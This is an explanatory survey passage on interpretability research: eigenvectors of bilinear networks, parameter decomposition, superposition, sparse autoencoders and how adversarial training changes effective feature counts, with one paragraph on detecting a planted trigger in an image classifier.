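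The pictures also show overfitting. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors have large values at stray pixels near the edge, where few digits have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these spots and made the pictures look more like digits. Dropout had little effect, even at fractions above 50%, and shifting the training images only smeared the spots. The evidence conflicts on whether noise also simplifies the network, since the main text reports fewer important eigenvalues with more noise but the measurements in an appendix show more. A penalty on large weights did reduce the number of important eigenvalues.

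To test whether the eigenvectors have the expected effect, Pearce and colleagues turned them into masks, patterns that they added to every test image. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding one directly could activate several. They therefore calculated a mask m for each eigenvector that satisfies

m · uᵢ = 1 for the chosen eigenvector, and m · uⱼ = 0 for the others in the set

Masks made from eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they caused the network to misread many more images as 3s. For a network trained without noise, masks confined to edge pixels that are inked in fewer than 1% of images also caused misreadings, which confirms that the stray spots affect its answers. Shuffling a mask also destroys its smoothness, so smooth masks unrelated to the digit would be a stricter control for the first experiment.

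### Casper's rule in a bilinear network

Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on Casper's secret labelling rule. The method can't analyse his CNN, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two logits. The eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue shows the handwritten 1 from the rule. Images similar to the 1 overlap with its positive regions, and images similar to the negative of the 1 overlap with its negative regions. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seem to fit peculiarities of the training images, and they disappeared with more regularisation. This analysis didn't require the clue picture or any other images.

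The result is impressively clean, but the rule suits a bilinear layer perfectly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's condition for class 0, a score s within a certain band, is the same as

(s + 12,533.5)² < 4,771.5²

The score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the rule is one squared sum and a threshold. A bilinear network needs only one eigenvector and some constants to compute it. The researchers found that adding constants to the layer helped greatly with this task, but not with ordinary digit recognition. The experiment shows that the method can recover a rule of this form from the weights. It can't show how Casper's CNN computes the rule, since that network has different weights.

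### Quadratic approximations of ordinary MLPs

An ordinary ReLU network can be approximated by a quadratic formula, which has eigenvectors of its own. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, did this for an MNIST MLP with one hidden layer. They assumed that the images of each digit follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same averages and covariances as the real ones. Each neuron's weighted sum then has a Gaussian distribution too, if we consider one digit at a time. If its mean is μ and its standard deviation is σ, the neuron's average activation is

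μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Similar formulas give the best linear approximation of the whole network without running it on any images. The quadratic version involves 307,720 products of pixels, too many for an exact solution with these distributions, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler case and adjusted the result on artificial samples.

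The quadratic approximation accounts for over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Its top eigenvector for the digit 3, drawn at different points in training, shows the digit emerging from noise. The digit is clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, after which the network begins to overfit and artefacts appear.

They also showed that the original ReLU network depends on the ten directions that the linear approximation uses in the 784-dimensional image space. When they removed the four most important directions from the test images, the network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

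Eigenvector analysis therefore doesn't require a special architecture, at least for a small MLP. But the eigenvectors describe the approximation rather than the network itself, and the 5% of the variance it misses could matter most for hard cases, such as telling 4 from 9. The calculation also covers only one hidden layer, and the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs.

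### Bilinear language models

The ten logits of a digit classifier are obvious outputs to decompose, but a middle layer of a language model has no equivalent set. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which learn meaningful directions, called features, from a model's activations. The weights then determine how a layer builds each output feature from pairs of input features.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow. It depends mostly on products of two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that would otherwise favour words such as "bad". Neither kind has much effect by itself. As in the x₁x₂ example, two eigenvalues stand out, here 0.62 and −0.66. The activation calculated from their eigenvectors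 alone correlated at 0.76 with the feature's real activation on inputs where it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

A broader test covered many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the real activation. These correlations were calculated only on inputs where the feature is active, and they are generally lower on other inputs. They also depend on how the sparse autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly improved. Researchers using this method can read a feature's computation from the weights, but they still need data to choose which features to explain.

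The eigenvectors for a single output must also be at right angles to each other, but the features a network uses need not be. Pearce and colleagues expect this constraint to limit interpretability when many eigenvalues are large.

Bilinear models perform only slightly worse than models with SwiGLU, the layer type common in current language models. With the same amount of data, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 on the stories, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU model. With the same training time, the losses were almost equal.

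*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers fall further behind in some settings, and proposes a different activation function to close the gap. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), deployed models still use other gated layers, so anyone who wants a bilinear one has to train it from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gradually removing the non-linear part of its layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

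Reading weights could be especially useful for finding hidden triggers. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed a score that measures how similar two bilinear networks are without using test images. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scale factor. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers, then planted a trigger by adding a small black diamond to some training images and labelling them "9". Comparing outputs on clean images missed the change, but the score detected it and traced it to the output for 9. The method requires a clean version of the network, which a user who downloads a suspicious model may not have.

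### Parameter decomposition

Another line of work keeps the original architecture and splits its weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long list and look for components that meet three conditions:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
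3. Each component is as simple as possible.

A layer with two inputs that copies both to its output shows why the second condition matters. Its weights form a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can split this table into one component that copies the first input and another that copies the second, or into one that acts along (1, 1) and another that acts along (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the same table. If only one input is ever on at a time, the first split needs one component at a time and the second needs two, so the method chooses the first. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), it chooses the second. Because the weights are the same in both cases, the method has to run the network on data to choose between the splits.

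Braun's group recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models this way. But each component was as large as the whole network, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation needed by splitting each weight table into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to the output along another, u. For each input, a small trained network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the output stays the same. Training pushes the values of g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if reducing it would change the output.

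Random partial removal is a stricter test than removing all unimportant subcomponents at once. Two subcomponents could have opposite effects that cancel, so removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it. Random partial removal counts both as important.

These experiments still used toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their version, VPD, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. It split 24 weight tables into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token.

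Many subcomponents have a recognisable role, such as responding to forms of "to be". One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads, which a study of single heads would miss. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing subcomponents by hand. When they gave the method up to eight times as much capacity, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so it does not seem to split the model into ever finer parts.

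The decomposition is far from complete. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers apply the importance values. The original model reached that level after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the search for damaging removals, but by 160 steps the output bears almost no relation to the original. The researchers argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, but removing some combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts still badly damages the output.

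It is also uncertain whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which learns weight components and activation features together. A language model had to pick out the one text in five that doesn't activate a component, so guessing would score 0.20.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
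| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

VPD remained near chance on the two larger models when Cao and colleagues ignored weak activations. But they decomposed only one weight table per model, while Bushnaq's group decomposed all of its model's tables together, so VPD may not have performed at its best. In Qwen-3-8B, removing components found by the new method changed the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for components found by VPD.

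The new method succeeds by relying more on activations, so it is further from reading weights alone. In contrast, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weights of models as large as Qwen3.5-27B into units with few connections, and one variant finds useful units without any data. Its main test is how small and accurate the resulting circuits are, so the units may still be hard to interpret.

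## Counting features that share neurons

The eigenvectors of a bilinear network are at right angles to one another, and a layer of N neurons has room for only N such directions. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons only if some of the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as an explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

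### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and must encode which of three strokes an image contains: a bar, a loop or a diagonal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement that nearly does this. Each stroke gets a direction 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0) for the bar, (−0.5, 0.87) for the loop and (−0.5, −0.87) for the diagonal. The layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and they are the sum of the directions of the strokes present. To read a stroke, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that stroke's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

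| Strokes in the image | A | B | Bar | Loop | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bar and loop | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an image contains only a bar, the three totals before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative totals to 0. Any single stroke is therefore recovered exactly. When two strokes appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and an image with all three produces the same output as a blank one.

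The neurons in this layer are hard to interpret one at a time. Neuron A responds to all three strokes, and the images that lower it most are a mixture of loops and diagonals. Ablating A by fixing it at zero removes the bar, but also lowers the readings for the loop and the diagonal from 1 to 0.75. Switching to other perpendicular directions cannot fix this, because there are three strokes and a two-dimensional space can hold only two such directions.

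But a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If the layer stored only the bar and the loop, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons would respond to both strokes. Because these directions are at right angles, a researcher who found them could still separate the strokes completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

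### Why rare features can share

Superposition works well when features are rare. Suppose a single neuron's activation is 1 for a bar, −1 for a loop, and 0 for both or neither. If each stroke independently appears in 5% of images, they appear together in 0.25%, and the network misses both. This gives an average of 0.005 misread strokes per image. If the neuron stored only the bar and the network always reported no loop, the average would be 0.05, ten times as high.

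This works only if the reading is non-linear. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear formula for either stroke explains only half of its variance, however rare the strokes are. A weak result from a linear probe may therefore mean that a feature is in superposition rather than missing.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much overlap can help in a model of this kind that cubes its totals instead of applying ReLU. Without overlap, the maximum reduction in loss is proportional to the layer's number of neurons. With overlap and very rare features, it is proportional to the cube of that number, so doubling the number of neurons in a large layer raises the maximum reduction roughly eightfold instead of twofold. Overlap brings no such gain if the output is linear.

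Strokes in handwritten digits are fairly common, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the images and several digits share many of their strokes. Superposition is therefore less useful in an MNIST network than in a language model, which has to represent thousands of rare topics.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the overlapping directions from recorded activations. The weights of the original network stay fixed. From a list h of N activations, the autoencoder computes a longer list f of D numbers, then uses f to rebuild h:

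f = ReLU(Eh + b)

h′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is the activation of the corresponding learned feature. Training adjusts E, b and the directions to minimise

loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_D)

The first term measures how badly h′ matches h. The second penalizes the total activation of the learned features, so the autoencoder represents each input with only a few of them. A larger λ makes it use fewer.

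The penalty also shrinks activations. If a single direction of length 1 reconstructs an activation of size a, the loss is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, an activation of 1 becomes 0.95, and anything below 0.05 becomes 0.

Removing the sparsity penalty would not solve the problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed autoencoders without it in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In one of their examples, which has the same geometry as the three strokes, the features are present at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but an autoencoder that has learned exactly the right directions gives them activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. They proved that an autoencoder does not in general fully recover the true features, but that it does if the features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

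### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders to measure how much superposition a layer contains:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. Add up the activation of each learned feature over many inputs, and divide by the total for all learned features. This gives each feature a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.
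3. Calculate the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). The sum in the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares.
4. Divide F by the number of neurons N. A result above 1 counts as superposition.

Suppose three learned features in a two-neuron layer have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The entropy is 1.04, so F is about 2.83, or 1.41 per neuron. F would be exactly 3 if the shares were equal, and only 1.12 if they were 98%, 1% and 1%.

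Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a way that gives rare ones little weight. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. This can't be literally true in the last example, because three features need three neurons to avoid overlapping, even if two of them are seldom active. F measures how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the learned features, but it doesn't directly measure the angles between them.

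To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models to compress 20 known features into five neurons. They varied how rare the features were, which changes how many a model represents. A toy model's weights show the correct feature directions, so they used the weights to calculate reference values. They then trained an autoencoder with 40 learned features on each model's activations alone. The values measured from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed on the autoencoders, giving values from 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected.

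The correlation shows that the method can rank toy models by superposition. It is weaker evidence that a particular value, such as 1.4 features per neuron, is accurate, because the correlation would be the same if every value were 50% too high.

A second check used small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. These tasks need nearly all of their features on every input, so the features can't share neurons. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the models, F per neuron rose to about 1 and no further. Models compressed beyond that point failed at the task.

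### Why adversarial training should reduce superposition

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Superposition may explain why such inputs are so easy to make. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 20 others. An attacker who raises each of the 20 by 0.1 changes the reading of the first by 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, though no single change is noticeable. In ordinary inputs, so many features seldom rise together.

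*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, reports that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled in its toy models as superposition formed. It also predicts that a network must lose superposition, and with it some of its features, to become robust.

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust. At each step, the program first looks for the small change δ to the image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image:

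minimise over the weights: average of max loss(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to about 25 of the 255 grey levels. The program finds δ by gradient ascent on the pixels, as for optimised images, but keeps δ within this limit.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the prediction on toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons, using a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron. In the pair of models the paper compares in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

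### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Bereska and colleagues tried this on real images, with four strengths of training: ε = 0 (ordinary training), 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their single-layer networks were MLPs with 8, 32, 128 or 512 hidden neurons and CNNs with 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters. They also trained a deeper version of each kind. They varied the difficulty of the task by using 2, 3, 5 or all 10 classes. They used a separate autoencoder for each layer, with λ = 0.1 and four times as many learned features as the layer had neurons.

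For each layer, they fitted a straight line to F as ε increased and divided the line's slope by the value of F at ε = 0. A normalized slope of −2, for example, means that F is 60% lower at ε = 0.3 than after ordinary training.

Adversarial training did not always reduce superposition, which would have made every slope negative. With two classes, F consistently grew, sometimes doubling, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers. Networks with three classes were in between, and F often rose at ε = 0.1 before falling at 0.3. Fashion-MNIST, the harder dataset, had more negative slopes than MNIST, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

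Whether F rose or fell also depended on the network's size. In single-layer networks with 8 neurons or 8 filters, F fell for every number of classes, but with 512 neurons or 64 filters, it rose even for ten classes.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it has to discard some features. They call these regimes abundance and scarcity. The supporting trends are strong (p < 0.001 for both the number of classes and the size of single-layer networks), but the explanation is imprecise because nobody can yet predict where one regime ends and the other begins. Some results also don't fit. F was occasionally lower for MLPs with two classes than with three, and the evidence from CNNs was consistently stronger than that from MLPs, for unknown reasons.

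Another possible reason the narrow networks have few features is that they learned little. An MLP with 8 neurons may fail to learn ten digits under a strong attack. Each network's accuracy would show whether this happened.

The growth in effective features in wide networks does not necessarily mean more superposition. If F in a 512-neuron layer doubles from 100 to 200, the layer still has more than two neurons for every effective feature. The hypothesis that robust networks give up superposition does not apply to a layer that had none to begin with. F would have to rise in a layer that already has more than one effective feature per neuron to contradict the hypothesis.

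Bereska and colleagues also fitted the slopes to measurements from normal and attacked images together, and the attacks grew stronger as the training did. Attacks can activate extra features by themselves. In the last stage of a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active learned features on normal images and 351 on attacked ones. This effect could explain part of the growth but not the falls, so the falls are the more secure finding. Fitting the slopes to normal images alone would avoid the problem.

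### ResNet-18 and Pythia-70M

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to 50% in the early layers and increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared and the reduction in the early ones became smaller. They suggest that early layers respond to fine details that an attacker can easily change, while later layers hold more meaningful features that are safer to add.

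We can learn little about superposition from a ratio such as this fourfold growth. F cannot exceed the number of learned features, which was four times the number of neurons. A layer in which F quadrupled must therefore have had at most one effective feature per neuron before adversarial training, which the study defines as no superposition.

Gorton and Lewis got a different result for the same type of network trained on ImageNet. They measured reconstruction error, reasoning that a layer with more features packed into it is harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct. At a fixed number of active learned features, the autoencoders reconstructed robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. The two results may not conflict, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a ResNet-18 may be in the scarcity regime there but not on CIFAR-10. The two measures are also very different,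 and Shi and colleagues regard both as indirect. Applying both to the same set of networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the data or from the measures.

Bereska and colleagues also measured F in Pythia-70M, which they did not train adversarially. They used existing autoencoders with 32,768 learned features for layers that output 512 numbers. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 learned features were active at some point. F for this layer is 5,600 in the study's text but 10,000 in a caption, so the layer has either 11 or 20 effective features per output. F was highest in MLP layers and lowest in attention layers.

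Both values are far higher than the MNIST experiments could have produced, partly because the size of the autoencoders limited the result to 4 features per neuron on MNIST and 64 on Pythia-70M. The language model probably does use much more superposition, since it has many more rare features to store, but these figures do not measure how much more.

### How much the count depends on the autoencoder

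An autoencoder's penalty on total activation can lead it to learn features that the network does not have. In the example with three strokes, a bar and a loop together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding these from the two correct directions takes a total activation of 2. A fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) takes a total of only 1, which halves the penalty. If the two strokes often occur together, a large enough autoencoder will tend to learn this combination as a separate feature, which changes F even though the network is the same.

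Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which artificial data had just two features in 100 dimensions. An autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed learned features had a lower loss than the best autoencoder with only two. The type of autoencoder can matter just as much. In another test, with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common types explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions, while a third type found 99.9% of them.

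Bereska and colleagues examined this problem in networks with 64 hidden neurons, using autoencoders of widely different sizes. F levelled off as the autoencoder grew when λ was 0.1 or 1, but kept rising when λ was 0.01. When λ was 10, most of the learned features vanished. The researchers recommend using F only to compare networks measured with identical settings, not as a literal count.

This is reasonable, but identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. With λ = 0.1, the penalty removes everything below 0.05, which matters more in a network whose activations are small. If adversarial training shrinks the activations, F may fall for that reason alone. Gorton and Lewis put the activations of their ResNet-18 networks on a common scale before training the autoencoders, which removes the most obvious such difference.

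### Autoencoders on random transformers

Even if the count is stable, the learned features may not be ones the network itself uses. With large models, researchers often judge features by automatic interpretability scores. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second step tests whether a language model can use the description to tell where the feature is active in other passages.

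In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. They scored 100 learned features for each autoencoder. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, and for the largest model the scores overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced every word in the input with new random noise each time it occurred. This closely resembles the result for pictures of neurons, where random directions also looked meaningful.

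Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure comes from the text. If a word's starting activations are a sum of a few rare features, multiplying them by a random weight matrix gives a sum of the same features along new directions. An autoencoder can find these directions, and a description such as "active on the word 'river'" will be accurate even though the model is untrained.

Autoencoders may still find some of what a model has learned. In the trained models, learned features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract meanings. In the random models, features at every depth stayed tied to one or a few words. The gap in scores was also wider for the smaller models.

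Other tests separate trained from random models much better. Shi and colleagues report one on a transformer trained on chess games, where the true board position is known. Features learned from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from a random model. They also describe autoencoders whose directions stayed frozen at random values. These scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, but did markedly worse when researchers used a few features to control how a language model completed a sentence. The weakness is therefore mainly in scores based on descriptions, since tests that use a known correct answer or an intervention are much harder to pass by accident.

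Neither is available for the MNIST counts, because nobody has a list of the strokes a digit classifier should represent. An untrained network is still an easy control. Random neurons like Alpaydin's keep most of the information about the digit, so an autoencoder might find nearly as many effective features in an untrained layer as in a trained one. If so, a change in F after adversarial training could reflect how much of the image the layer preserves rather than how many features the network has learned.
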